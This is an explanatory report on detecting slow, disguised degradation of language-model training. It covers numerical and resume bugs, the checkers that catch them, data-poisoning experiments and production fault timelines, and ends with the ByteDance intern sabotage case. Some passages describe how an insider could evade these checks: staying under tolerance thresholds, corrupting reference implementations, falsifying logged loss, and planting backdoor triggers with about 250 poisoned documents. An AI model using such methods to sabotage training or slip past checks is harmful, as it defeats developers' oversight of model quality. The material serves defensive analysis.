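In one of Plumbline's cases, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a training step did not change at all, while the loss looked normal. The software stored and updated the weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only about two or three significant digits, and used a learning rate of 0.000005. On its first step, AdamW typically changes each weight by about the learning rate. For a weight just above 0.002, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.000015 apart, and any change smaller than half that gap is lost to rounding. The gaps are wider for larger weights,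 so a typical first step is too small to change any weight above about 0.002.

If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, a plausible value for a language model, about 92% of them are above that size. The real spread is unknown, so the close match with the measured share is partly luck, but it shows that rounding alone can explain the result. The lost changes also don't add up, because each step starts from the rounded weight.

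The usual signals miss this fault. The loss still falls because the remaining weights continue to learn, and the gradient norm looks normal because the gradients are correct and the software calculates the norm before the update. The fault closely resembles slow degradation because the job runs at full speed with a smooth loss curve, but most of each correction never reaches the model. Comparing the weights before and after a single step reveals the fault.

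Another fault appeared when a run resumed from a checkpoint. AdamW's running averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. To correct this, the optimizer divides each average by

1 − β^t

where t is the number of steps so far and β, slightly below 1, sets how slowly the average changes. After thousands of steps this factor is practically 1. But if a resumed run restores the averages and restarts the count, the optimizer corrects averages that no longer need it. With β at 0.9 for the gradients and 0.95 for their squares, both common settings, the next update is √0.05 / 0.1, or about 2.2 times, too large. With 0.999 for the squares, it is only about a third of the right size.

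On GLM-5.3-Flash, another of the models, the optimizer failed to restore its step count in this way. The resumed run's loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeating the uninterrupted run changed the loss by no more than 0.02%. The largest gap was about 185 times the largest normal difference, so it would be obvious to anyone comparing the two curves. But a team in production has no uninterrupted run to compare with, and because it usually resumes after a crash or a change of settings, it can easily attribute an odd loss to one of those. The 3.7% is also a maximum, so it doesn't show how much lasting harm the fault did.

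A comparison run can still miss errors if the tolerance is too loose. Wen and colleagues mention an Nvidia test that accepts a resumed run if its loss is within 1% of the uninterrupted run's. That test would catch a 3.7% difference but pass one of 0.5%, which is still 25 times the normal variation measured here. Plumbline compares the saved and loaded states bit by bit instead of comparing losses, so it catches a wrong step count before training continues.

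### Removing the noise instead of averaging it

Checks of single components succeed where summary signals fail because they face much less noise. In the detection formula, the delay depends on the square of the noise-to-shift ratio. The loss curve is noisy, so a monitor that uses it needs time to accumulate evidence. A check of one component measures the shift where it is largest, before other layers absorb it, and often compares it against a reference that allows no noise. If two copies of a layer must be identical, a single observation of a difference is enough. TrainCheck's rule for the BLOOM bug responds to a difference of 0.00000001 in one value.

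Some checks still have to allow for rounding. Plumbline calculates the gradient of each part of a model in two independent ways and reports a fault if the difference exceeds four times the normal variation. The difference reached 3.44 times that variation in steps without a known defect, and was at least 4.35 times in the steps that failed because of a known defect. The margin on either side of the limit is narrow, and a smaller defect would pass. Like the Berlin detector for hardware faults, and unlike an exact comparison, this check has a threshold that an informed adversary could try to stay below.

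### When someone can alter the checks

None of these studies included an adversary. Their results depend on a working checker, a correct reference and genuine recorded numbers, and a saboteur with enough access could tamper with any of the three.

The checker is vulnerable to tampering if it runs inside the program it checks. TrainCheck replaces some of the program's functions with versions that record what they do, so anyone who controls the program could also control what TrainCheck records. It also can't analyse code that a compiler has optimised in certain ways, or components written in languages other than Python. A separate team could reduce the risk of tampering by running the checks on its own machines, using a copy of the production code that the training engineers can't change.

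Plumbline's procedures would help against deliberate degradation, although Wen and colleagues designed them to prevent mistakes. The rules are fixed for each version of the system. If a check's tolerance could hide a fault, the check passes only if it also catches a fault that the software has inserted on purpose. A comparison that can't be completed never counts as a pass, and a human reviewer confirms each problem. Someone who disabled a check would therefore leave an obvious gap. But the procedures don't protect against a dishonest reviewer or someone who can change the rules.

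TTrace and Plumbline test the software before a long run, which works well for bugs that are already there. They would miss a change made halfway through unless the team repeated the tests, and teams change code often. TrainCheck has an advantage here because it checks continuously.

A corrupted reference is harder to deal with, because the run can match it even though both are wrong. TrainCheck learns its rules from example programs, and if those contain the same fault, it may treat the fault as normal. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that faults can similarly go undetected when the framework and the reference share code. Shared code is common, since 27 of their 61 problems came from software the framework depends on. An attacker who altered a widely used library could affect both the run and a carelessly chosen reference.

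Frontier developers may also lack an official reference implementation. Amazon was testing released models, whose makers had usually published code and weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no suitable reference implementation yet, so Plumbline did not assess its layers. A laboratory with a new design would have to write a second implementation. To be useful against sabotage, this should come from people who did not write the first and who have separate access rights. That makes it expensive, although it only needs to run small models for a few steps.

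Recorded metrics are the weakest evidence against an insider, because the loss on a dashboard is only a number that the training software has written to a log. The loss can also mislead by accident, as it did during BLOOM's training, when it looked normal because each processor kept using its own copy of the affected layers. The damage appeared when engineers merged the copies into the single model that people would use. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and found that merging raised the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and 3.1% after 4,000.

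Recalculating validation loss from the saved checkpoints, on a separate system and on text that the training team can't alter, would expose a falsified log because the values wouldn't match. The team would still need a forecast of the loss to recognise that training was going worse than expected.

Like recomputation, even a trustworthy checker with an independent reference can't detect a bad choice that the software carries out correctly. TrainCheck deliberately excludes poorly chosen hyperparameters from its scope. Plumbline's data check confirms that the model receives the right tokens from each conversation, but doesn't assess whether the conversation is worth learning from.

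## Experiments in which training was degraded on purpose

Someone who tampers with a run's training data can make the model worse even when the hardware and software work correctly. Security researchers call this data poisoning. In their experiments, unlike the hardware and software studies, a person chooses the fault. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) distinguishes three aims. A targeted attack makes the model misjudge one particular example, a backdoor attack makes it misbehave whenever a trigger appears, and an indiscriminate attack lowers its accuracy in general. Only indiscriminate poisoning corresponds to slow degradation, but most poisoning research on language models has studied backdoors.

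### Image classifiers, 2021 to 2023

The older experiments used image classifiers and are now mainly of historical interest, but they measured how much harmful data it takes to do general damage. In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that existing methods barely affected neural networks, partly because most of them designed harmful examples one at a time, which is too slow for a large model. They developed a faster method, and *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) describes their later, more effective one. The table shows the percentage points of test accuracy lost with the 2022 method, then with the 2023 method.

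| Harmful images added, relative to clean ones | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | TinyImageNet (more varied photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1 / 9.6 | 5.5 / 13.7 | 4.4 / 13.2 |
| 10% | 1.3 / 20.1 | 6.3 / 16.4 | 6.5 / 16.1 |
| 100% | 4.8 / 23.8 | 17.2 / 18.3 | 14.3 / 20.2 |

The 2023 paper also explains why there is a limit. Training settles on a model when the corrections from all examples cancel out. For a particular damaged model to be the result, the harmful examples must balance the clean ones:

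(1 − λ) × g(clean) + λ × g(harmful) = 0

Here λ is the harmful share of the data and g is the average gradient at the damaged model. With the usual classification loss, a single example can contribute only a limited gradient in the required direction, so the saboteur needs many harmful examples. For the damaged models in the table, Lu and colleagues estimated that the saboteur would need about as many harmful images as clean ones.

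This supports the view that large general damage takes a lot of data, but less strongly than it seems. The minimum amount of harmful data that the researchers could prove necessary for these networks is 4 to 11 times lower than their estimate, which they preferred because it predicted the results better. Both figures are also for reaching one particular damaged model. On CIFAR-10, 3% harmful data did almost two-thirds of the damage done by overwriting the weights directly. The newer method did more than twice as much harm as earlier ones with the same 3%, so earlier attacks did little damage partly because their methods were weak.

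Both papers measured test accuracy after retraining, so the results don't show whether the loss or gradient norm would have looked unusual. Even without a clean run to compare with, a team would probably have noticed the larger drops, because this type of network is known to reach about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 81% would suggest a problem. But a team training a new frontier model has no published score to compare with.

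Making the harmful images less conspicuous also made them less effective. When the researchers kept them within the normal range of pixel values, the 3% dose lowered accuracy on MNIST by 5.9 points instead of 9.6. A filter that removed examples with unusual gradients reduced the drop further, to 4.4 points.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, claimed that someone could degrade a model by controlling only the order in which it sees its training examples. They tested this on small image and news-article classifiers, each trained for 50 to 200 passes through its data. In the most severe cases, the image classifiers did little better than guessing.

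The milder cases matter more for monitoring because the training signals looked excellent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, training accuracy was about 100% and training loss rounded to zero with or without interference, but interference reduced test accuracy from 76% to 51–54%. On CIFAR-10, the degraded models had higher training accuracy than the normal one (over 99%, compared with 96%) but scored 11 to 12 points lower on the test. The models had memorised their training examples without learning what the examples had in common. A team that watched only the training curves would have thought the run was going well, but a held-out test would have shown the problem. The milder interference hardly affected the news classifier.

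Shumailov and colleagues also interfered during a single pass and then let training continue normally. In one case, accuracy was still 3 points lower 90 passes later. A check that detects only active faults would have found nothing during those 90 passes.

### General damage in language models

The closest test to slow degradation on a language model is recent. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with a controlled share of harmful text, either gibberish or replies that switched language. For comparison, they trained clean models with the same architecture, number of tokens and schedule. Every 500 steps, they measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on clean held-out text. They defined the damage as

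Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1

For small differences, Δ is nearly equal to the gap in loss, so a 1% increase in perplexity is about 0.01 nats. The damage roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the harmful share of the tokens and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a determines how much harm a small share can do. Halder and colleagues prove that under standard smoothness assumptions it should be 2. Clean training leaves the model at the bottom of a valley in the loss. A small share of bad data moves it a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the loss rises with the square of the distance. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% would then reduce the damage a hundredfold.

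But the measured exponents were not whole numbers. As a possible explanation, the researchers analysed a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. Its exponent is q/(q+2) when data are limited and 2 − 2/q when they are plentiful, where a smaller q means extreme examples are more common. With q = 3, a tenfold reduction in the harmful share reduces the damage only 4-fold when data are limited and 21-fold when they are plentiful. Small harmful shares could therefore do more general harm than the smooth theory predicts, though the researchers call the step from this simplified model to real language models a modelling hypothesis.

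Larger models had both a larger C and a larger exponent a by the end of their training budgets. A larger C increases the damage, but a larger a makes the damage shrink faster as the harmful share falls. The trend therefore doesn't show whether a frontier model would be more or less vulnerable to a small harmful share.

The experiment measured damage by comparison with a clean model and did not test whether a team without a clean model could detect the damage. At a loss of around 3 nats, which is typical for models this small, the forecast errors in *Signal and Noise* would correspond to perplexity increases of about 1% and 3%, so a team with only a forecast could miss damage of that size. The results may also understate what a saboteur could do, because all the harmful text carried a recognisable marker, so the models could have learned to treat it separately from ordinary text.

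Some of the damage may reflect lost training, since harmful text took the place of useful text. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* by adding random tokens to the training data of models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With 5% noise, the loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%, and with 20% noise it rose by about 1%. The increase was smaller when they compared models that had seen the same amount of clean text. They argue that noise interferes little with learning because it never resembles real text. If so, 5% random noise wastes roughly 5% of the compute and does little other harm.

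The noise would be much easier to detect than the harm it did. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 has a loss of around 10.8 nats, however good the model is, so 5% of such tokens could raise the average training loss by up to 0.4 nats. The loss on clean text rose by only about 0.006 nats. A team that had forecast its training loss from clean data would notice the rise in training loss immediately, and could find the cause by reading the documents with the highest loss.

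Some poor data is more harmful than random noise. In the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues, for instance, repeated documents did far more harm for their share of the data. By contrast, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added toxic text to the training data of a one-billion-weight model, up to a quarter of the total, and found that moderate amounts raised its score on the knowledge test MMLU. Neither a saboteur nor a training team can therefore rely on how bad data looks to judge whether it will harm the model.

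### When bad data makes a run fail visibly

Noisy data can also make training break down, as Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, using 20 random seeds for each configuration. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps, a test that doesn't require a clean run for comparison. None of the runs on clean data diverged. With 5% noise, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15% of runs.

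Ru and colleagues had seen no such failures even with 20% noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of noise, and also found that larger models, especially deeper ones, diverged more often. Crude interference might therefore set off an alarm on a large model, but the team would not necessarily diagnose it correctly. In one example with 15% noise, two of four runs diverged, although only the seed differed. A team that restarted such a run and got past the problem could easily blame bad luck.

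Activation statistics could help diagnose why a run diverged. Zhang and colleagues looked at the largest attention score at step 1,000. Noisy data began to cause divergence when this score exceeded about 1,800, whereas an excessive learning rate did so at about 4,000. The measurement can therefore help distinguish bad data from an excessive learning rate, but it can't show whether either was deliberate. The thresholds describe groups of 20 runs, so they are less reliable for a single run. Because the study counted only divergence, it doesn't show how much worse the stable runs became.

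### Damage to one skill

Damage can also be limited to a single skill and barely change the average loss. A test of that skill could still show a drop much larger than the test's usual noise, so detection depends mainly on whether the team runs it.

*Layer of Truth* (2025), which continued training language models on text containing false claims, gives an example of narrow damage appearing before general damage. At first, the models repeated these claims and justified them fluently. Their language became repetitive and incoherent only later, typically after 1,000 steps. Questions about the affected facts would therefore have exposed the damage earlier than a test of fluency.

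*PoisonForge* (2026) altered models' behaviour on particular tasks with a poisoning budget of 1%, then tested them on the general benchmarks MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge. Across 12 pairs of clean and poisoned models, scores differed by 1.0 percentage point on average and never by more than 3.4. In 16 of the 36 comparisons, the poisoned model scored slightly higher. The paper reasonably concludes that general capability was effectively unchanged, but the test could have missed a modest general loss. By the rough estimate given earlier for OLMo 2, one point on HellaSwag corresponds to about a third of the pre-training compute.

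*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish in response to a trigger. For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if the loss on each of those tokens were 10 nats higher than on normal text, the average training loss would rise by less than 0.00002 nats. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text. In separate fine-tuning experiments, poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

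Souly and colleagues meant their attack to leave the model's ordinary abilities intact, so they did not test degradation. Their result shows that normal loss and benchmark scores can't rule out a small, deliberate change to the data, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model generally worse.

A saboteur trying to slow a rival by damaging specific skills would target the ones that matter most to the rival, such as programming, but the rival probably tests those most often. Programming scores are not very informative early in training, however, so damage done then could go unnoticed for a long time.

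### What carries over to a frontier run

Three percent of CIFAR-10 is little more than a thousand images, while 3% of the training data for K2-Horizon's largest model would be about 450 billion tokens. An outsider would struggle to supply that much. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, but this would be only about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open training dataset. An insider who controls the data mixture could change a much larger share. The image experiments are also closer to an insider's position because they assumed the attacker knew the training data, the model and the training procedure.

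Production teams also filter their data, and even a simple filter should remove much of the gibberish and random noise used in these experiments. Halder's and Ru's groups added harmful text to data they had already prepared, so their results apply best to someone who can interfere after filtering. Text that has to pass a filter may do less damage, as the less conspicuous images did on MNIST, but the language-model experiments described here did not measure this.

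Of these results, the data-ordering ones probably apply least to large language models. The classifiers saw the same examples many times, so they could memorise their training data while getting worse on new data. Large language models usually see most of their text only once, so each batch is new to the model when the software calculates the loss, and memorisation can't hide a decline in the same way. Shumailov's group also began interfering only after a complete first pass through the data, and many language-model runs never begin a second. Memorisation can hide a decline more easily when a team repeats part of its data, as many do with their best sources, so held-out text is the safer measure in those runs.

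## How long real training teams took to notice and explain faults

In most of the experiments above, researchers knew that a fault was present and had a healthy run to compare with. Production teams usually have neither advantage. A few have published accounts of accidental faults in real runs, and for two of these faults we know how long the team took both to notice the problem and to explain it. The engineers training BLOOM took ten days to notice the fault and four more to explain it. Those training SmolLM3, a much smaller language model, took two days to notice theirs and one more to explain it.

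### Documented accidents

The table compares these two cases with other accidents. Many figures are missing because teams often describe a bug without saying how long it took to find.

| Run | What was wrong | First sign | Time until noticed | Further time until explained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (176 billion weights) | Gradient clipping skipped some copies of certain layers | Copies that no longer matched | 10 days | 4 days, including the fix | Up to 92,000 processor-hours of flawed training |
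| SmolLM3 (3 billion) | Processors drew identical random starting weights | Benchmark scores below those of a smaller model | 2 days, or 1 trillion tokens | Within 1 day | Full restart, about 18,000 processor-hours lost |
| Celerity (1.8 billion) | Numerical error in the loss at certain batch sizes | Late rise in training loss | About 127 billion tokens | Unclear | At least those tokens repeated |
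| A large run at Adept | One machine miscalculated | Invalid number in the loss | At once, but unclear for any earlier errors | Unclear, though the last test took under 17 minutes | Unclear |
| GPT-4.5 | Rare bug in a summation function | Several seemingly unrelated symptoms | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| A ByteDance run | Two machines with defective processors | Job hung during an evaluation | Unclear | Several days | Six machines removed while training continued |
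| 104-billion-weight forerunner of BLOOM | Starting weights too large | Training stalled | A few thousand steps | Unclear | Unclear |

The BLOOM figures come from Jiang and colleagues, who also explain why only the first processor's copies were clipped. The software needed to count each copied layer only once when calculating the overall gradient norm, but scale every copy's gradients when clipping. The bug made it skip the extra copies in both steps. The copies stayed identical until the norm first exceeded the clipping limit.

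BLOOM trained for three and a half months on 384 processors, so ten days was about a tenth of the run. A team that relied on the loss curve, which looked healthy, could have finished the run with unusable checkpoints.

SmolLM3's fault also did not show in the loss. Hugging Face trained the model on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 processors for nearly a month. For the first two days, the logs looked normal, and the loss and benchmark scores were improving. At about one trillion tokens, the team compared the scores with those of its previous model, SmolLM2, at the same point in training. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it had almost twice as many weights and better data.

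The cause was a bug in tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across processors. The processors sharing a layer all used the same random seed, so their pieces of the layer started with correlated weights instead of independent ones. The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, and restarted the run.

This was a large fault. Hugging Face estimates that the finished model would have performed about as well as SmolLM2 but cost almost twice as much to train, which is equivalent to losing nearly half the compute. The same comparison would have been much less likely to reveal a smaller fault. Wasting a tenth of the compute lowers the score on each of the five benchmarks by less than half a point, according to the rough estimate given earlier for OLMo 2.

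The comparison worked because SmolLM2 did not have the bug. It fits on a single processor, so its training had never used tensor parallelism. The team had run shorter trials of the 3-billion-weight model earlier, but those contained the bug and their results had seemed reasonable, so a forecast based on them would have included the damage. Two newer optimizers had often diverged in the trials, which led the team to choose AdamW. The team suspects that the bug contributed to the divergence but has not confirmed this.

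In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a different kind of accident in training runs for several released models, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its output, the software had also scored the models' written reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid this because it could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the models. An outside analysis, *A review of investigating the consequences of accidentally…*, reports that the company built an automatic detector for the mistake and used it to scan previous training runs. OpenAI found no clear harm but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Ordinary training curves probably wouldn't reveal such a fault, because the run is successfully optimising the wrong score.

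An obvious failure can have a cause that looks normal. The 104-billion-parameter forerunner of BLOOM could not get past the first few thousand training steps. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a chapter of a practitioners' handbook, attributes this largely to the spread of the random starting weights. The engineers had kept the training software's default of 0.02, which was much too large for that model, and they later used 0.0048 for BLOOM.

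### Narrowing down the cause

Engineers usually diagnose a fault by repeating part of the run and changing one thing at a time. In the simplest test, they reload a checkpoint from before the fault and train again with the same data, code and machines. If the fault returns at the same step, they suspect the data, the code or the weights. If it appears at a different step or disappears, they suspect hardware or a timing error in the software.

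Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, describe how this test exposed a faulty machine at Adept. An invalid number appeared in the loss. When the team restarted from the last good checkpoint, another appeared at a different step. This was suspicious but not conclusive, because ordinary training software rounds numbers slightly differently on each run. The team then made the software perform every operation in a fixed order. The invalid numbers still appeared at different steps, although everything before them matched exactly.

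One repeated run then produced a slightly different loss from the others, but no invalid numbers. This was silent data corruption, and the team wondered whether it had also affected earlier runs.

If a fault does return at the same step, engineers can skip the data around it. Google's engineers did this when training PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion weights, whose loss spiked about 20 times even though gradient clipping was on. They restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. But when they trained an earlier checkpoint on those same batches, the loss did not spike. The batches caused spikes only in combination with a particular state of the weights, so preventing a spike by skipping data does not prove that the data was bad.

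To find a faulty machine, engineers run the same calculation on many machines and compare the results. Adept ran a small fixed-order training job separately on each machine, and one gave a different result within 1,000 seconds. After the team replaced that machine, the run continued for weeks without an invalid number. Tests that checked only matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, sometimes missed such machines, because training also uses memory, the connections between chips, and other circuits.

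Elsen and colleagues at Adept write that errors usually appear within 1,000 seconds and almost never after 10,000. But ByteDance needed more than eight hours, or about 29,000 seconds, to identify machines with one silent fault. Both reports may be right, because the teams used different tests and ByteDance's fault appeared only with certain types of data. Adept's figures cover only the errors it found, and a machine that failed once a week would probably have passed its test.

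How machines disagree can also help explain a fault. Adept regularly compared checksums of the weights between machines and once found that about a third of them had one value and the rest had another. So many machines could not have made the same error independently. The explanation was that machines pass finished sums to one another in a ring, so if one sum is corrupted on the way, every later machine receives the wrong value.

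When SmolLM3's training speed kept dropping, Hugging Face reproduced the drops on a single machine, no matter which one it chose, so the cause probably wasn't a hardware defect. The team then found that runs with more planned steps had sharper drops, and traced the problem to the data-loading software, which was building an index that grew during training. The replacement software made the loss noisier because it read long documents in order, so one poor document could fill a whole batch. The team recognised this second fault only because it had seen a similar bug years before.

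Engineers can find faults in code by bisection. They test the version halfway between one known to work and a later one known to be faulty, then repeat this with whichever half contains the fault. Six tests can find one bad change among 64. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) recommends running a 50-step test after every update to the open-source software that the laboratory's own software is based on. The loss, gradient norm and peak memory use must match the previous version exactly, and if they don't, engineers bisect the update. The test has to be routine because there were 46 such updates in seven weeks. A mismatch is not always a bug, because an update may only change the order in which the software draws random numbers.

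Bisection is fast only if each test is short. In the earlier illustration, a lasting excess of 0.001 nats took 9,200 steps to detect. If every test had to run that long at full scale, six tests would take about 55,000 steps, or 12% of a run like K2-Horizon's.

Tests on smaller models use far less compute. To check tensor parallelism, Hugging Face trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with and without it, keeping everything else the same. The version with tensor parallelism consistently had a higher loss and lower benchmark scores, and the difference disappeared after the fix. The team could find the cause within a day because it had already tested almost every other difference between SmolLM2 and SmolLM3. This approach doesn't work for faults that appear only at full scale, or when too many things have changed to test each one.

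### ByteDance's automated search

ByteDance's production system, ByteRobust, runs many of these tests automatically. According to Wan and colleagues, if a live check clearly identifies a broken machine, the software removes it immediately. In less clear cases, it stops the job and tests the processors and the network. If they pass, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it undoes recent code changes. If the fault persists after that, and only then, it looks for a machine that silently returns wrong results.

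In the 19 very large jobs mentioned earlier, removing machines identified by live checks resolved 32.5% of failures, retrying resolved 22.7%, undoing code changes resolved 9.2%, and searching for a silently faulty machine resolved 1.2%. These figures leave about a third of the failures unaccounted for.

The search for a faulty machine uses an economical method. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23. The software first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, runs a reduced version of the job on each group, and notes which group fails. It then forms six new groups, each containing every sixth machine, and repeats the test. In the example that Wan and colleagues give, the failing groups are machines 12 to 15 and machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. The number x of the faulty machine therefore satisfies

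⌊x/4⌋ = 3 and x mod 6 = 1

and only machine 13 fits both conditions. The method assumes that a single machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical. The test also has to run long enough for the error to occur. If every group failed, the cause would more likely be something they all share, such as the code.

When the loss becomes invalid, ByteRobust adds a quicker test before restarting the job. If the standard processor and network tests find nothing, every machine runs one training step on a small model with fixed weights and input, and the software removes any machine whose result is not exactly right.

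Slow degradation would probably not trigger any of these tests. Wan and colleagues give a fivefold increase in the loss or gradient norm as an example of what ByteRobust treats as a sign of a fault. For K2-Horizon's largest model, the loss would have to rise from 0.88 to 4.4 nats, an increase about a thousand times the excess that wastes a tenth of the compute in the earlier example. An alarm like this is useful for keeping a job running, but not for protecting the model's quality.

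Automated diagnosis can also be wrong. If training works after ByteRobust undoes a code change, the system attributes the fault to the code, although an intermittent hardware fault could have stopped by chance. Code updates and hardware failures also tend to coincide at ByteDance, because the system holds non-urgent updates until the next interruption, or for 24 hours by default if none comes sooner. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that when a job restarts with new code, it is hard to tell whether a new fault comes from the code or the machines.

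Engineers reduce this problem by updating the code without changing machines wherever possible, and by recording every modification in a database. They also sometimes rewind a run by a few steps after an update and check that the new loss curve matches the old one exactly. This check would reveal an unintended change to the calculations, but not a fault that predates the update.

### The effort of a diagnosis

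ByteDance diagnoses most ordinary failures quickly. When there is a clear error message, engineers or software locate the fault within 2 to 15 minutes. But a communication failure that left a job hanging took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. After the evaluation failure in the table, the software removed six suspect machines and resumed training, so the team could wait several days for background tests, which showed that two of the machines had defective processors.

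*L4*, a 2025 study led by Zhihan Jiang, found that 89.9% of 428 training failures on one production platform required manual log analysis, according to Wen and colleagues. Diagnosing an escalated failure took 34.7 hours on average, and 41.9% of these cases took more than a day. Most took a day or less, so a minority of very long diagnoses must have raised the average. Slow degradation could take even longer to diagnose, because log analysis works only if the fault has left something unusual in the logs.

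Faults that appear late also waste more computation. Wen and colleagues cite an older study of 400 failed programs on a Microsoft platform, in which failures during model evaluation were 24% of the cases but used 81% of the processor time. On average, an evaluation failure used more than 13 times as much processor time as other failures did.

Experience can also mislead engineers about where to look. In a 2025 talk about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers described several unsolved problems that seemed to have different symptoms. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automatic summary of the talk, the team voted on the most likely cause, and the correct answer received the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library underlying most AI training, and a single fix removed all the symptoms. Someone found the bug by reading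 the code and noticing that OpenAI's run used a path that most users never reach.

Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes an engineer from the same talk who said that crashes occurring once every hundred or every thousand steps were "very easy to dismiss". The team kept investigating as a matter of discipline, but it could not treat every oddity as an emergency. Asked how often a run looks really bad and then turns out to be fine, one speaker estimated about half the time. The team also said it almost always starts a large run with many unresolved issues. Under these conditions, engineers may reasonably leave a small, unexplained shortfall in quality alone for some time.

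### Faults that nobody found

The documented delays come only from faults that somebody found and made public. A fault that slightly lowered a model's quality and stayed hidden until the end of the run would not appear in the table. Slow faults are the most likely to go unnoticed, so the known cases make detection look faster than it is.

The bias can be large. Suppose a fault begins on the first day of a 100-day run, and the chance of noticing it is the same every day, with an average wait of 200 days if the run never ended. The team would notice the fault during the run in only 39% of cases, after an average of 46 days. Anyone who looked only at published faults would conclude that such faults take about 46 days to find, when most of them go unnoticed. The real proportion of undetected faults is unknown, so the ten days for BLOOM and two for SmolLM3 can't show how long a typical slow fault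 would last.

Searching past training runs can fill part of this gap. OpenAI could scan its earlier runs because it knew exactly which mistake to look for. A scan for an unknown fault would need a general test of correctness and complete records of the old runs.

How long teams took to explain accidents is also a poor guide to how long they would take to find an intruder. BLOOM's engineers and those in *L4* were looking for a technical cause, not a culprit. OpenAI's engineers said they had built systems to distinguish hardware faults, data corruption, machine-learning bugs and timing errors in the code, all of which are normally accidental. A team that suspected sabotage would also check who had changed which files, and could identify a suspicious account before it understood the fault. But the search could also take much longer, because an intruder can delete evidence or stop interfering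 once the engineers begin to investigate. If the interference stopped, a restart would appear to have fixed the problem, and ByteRobust would treat the fault as temporary.

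## Known cases of sabotage and the problem of attribution

As far as anyone knows, the production faults described above were all accidents. Publicly documented sabotage of AI training is rare, and the best-known case, at ByteDance in 2024, apparently involved research projects rather than a frontier model. The closest examples of slow, disguised damage are two pieces of malware aimed at nuclear programmes. These cases give some idea of how long a team might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault.

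### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had caused enormous damage to AI training at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The company confirmed part of the story on 19 October. Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* that ByteDance admitted dismissing an intern in August who had "maliciously interfered" with model training. ByteDance said that the intern belonged to its commercial technology team and that its large models, online business and commercial projects were unaffected. It called reports that the incident involved 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated" but gave no figures of its own. Anonymous commenters disputed the company's account, according to Futurism.

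A company insider told the news service Yicai that the incident happened at the end of June, according to Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. ByteDance later dated the interference to June and July in a disciplinary notice of 5 November, quoted in 智东西's *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026). The company accused the intern of writing and altering code to attack a research project's training because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources.

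Later that month, news broke that a Beijing court had accepted ByteDance's suit against the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. In *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, Chen cites an unnamed insider who said the company sued because he had repeatedly denied wrongdoing. Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, describe the target of the sabotage as infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement that its large models were unaffected.

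Bloomberg saw a court ruling that ordered Tian Keyu, the former ByteDance intern, to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The payment was about 6% of the damages ByteDance had asked for. Tian, who now runs an AI start-up, said in an interview that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He accepted that this was wrong but described it as a kind of vigilante act. ByteDance did not comment on the dismissal, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*.

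The reported terms of the ruling don't show whether the court accepted that Tian had tampered with code. They also don't show whether the award was small because the damage was small or because ByteDance could not prove more damage.

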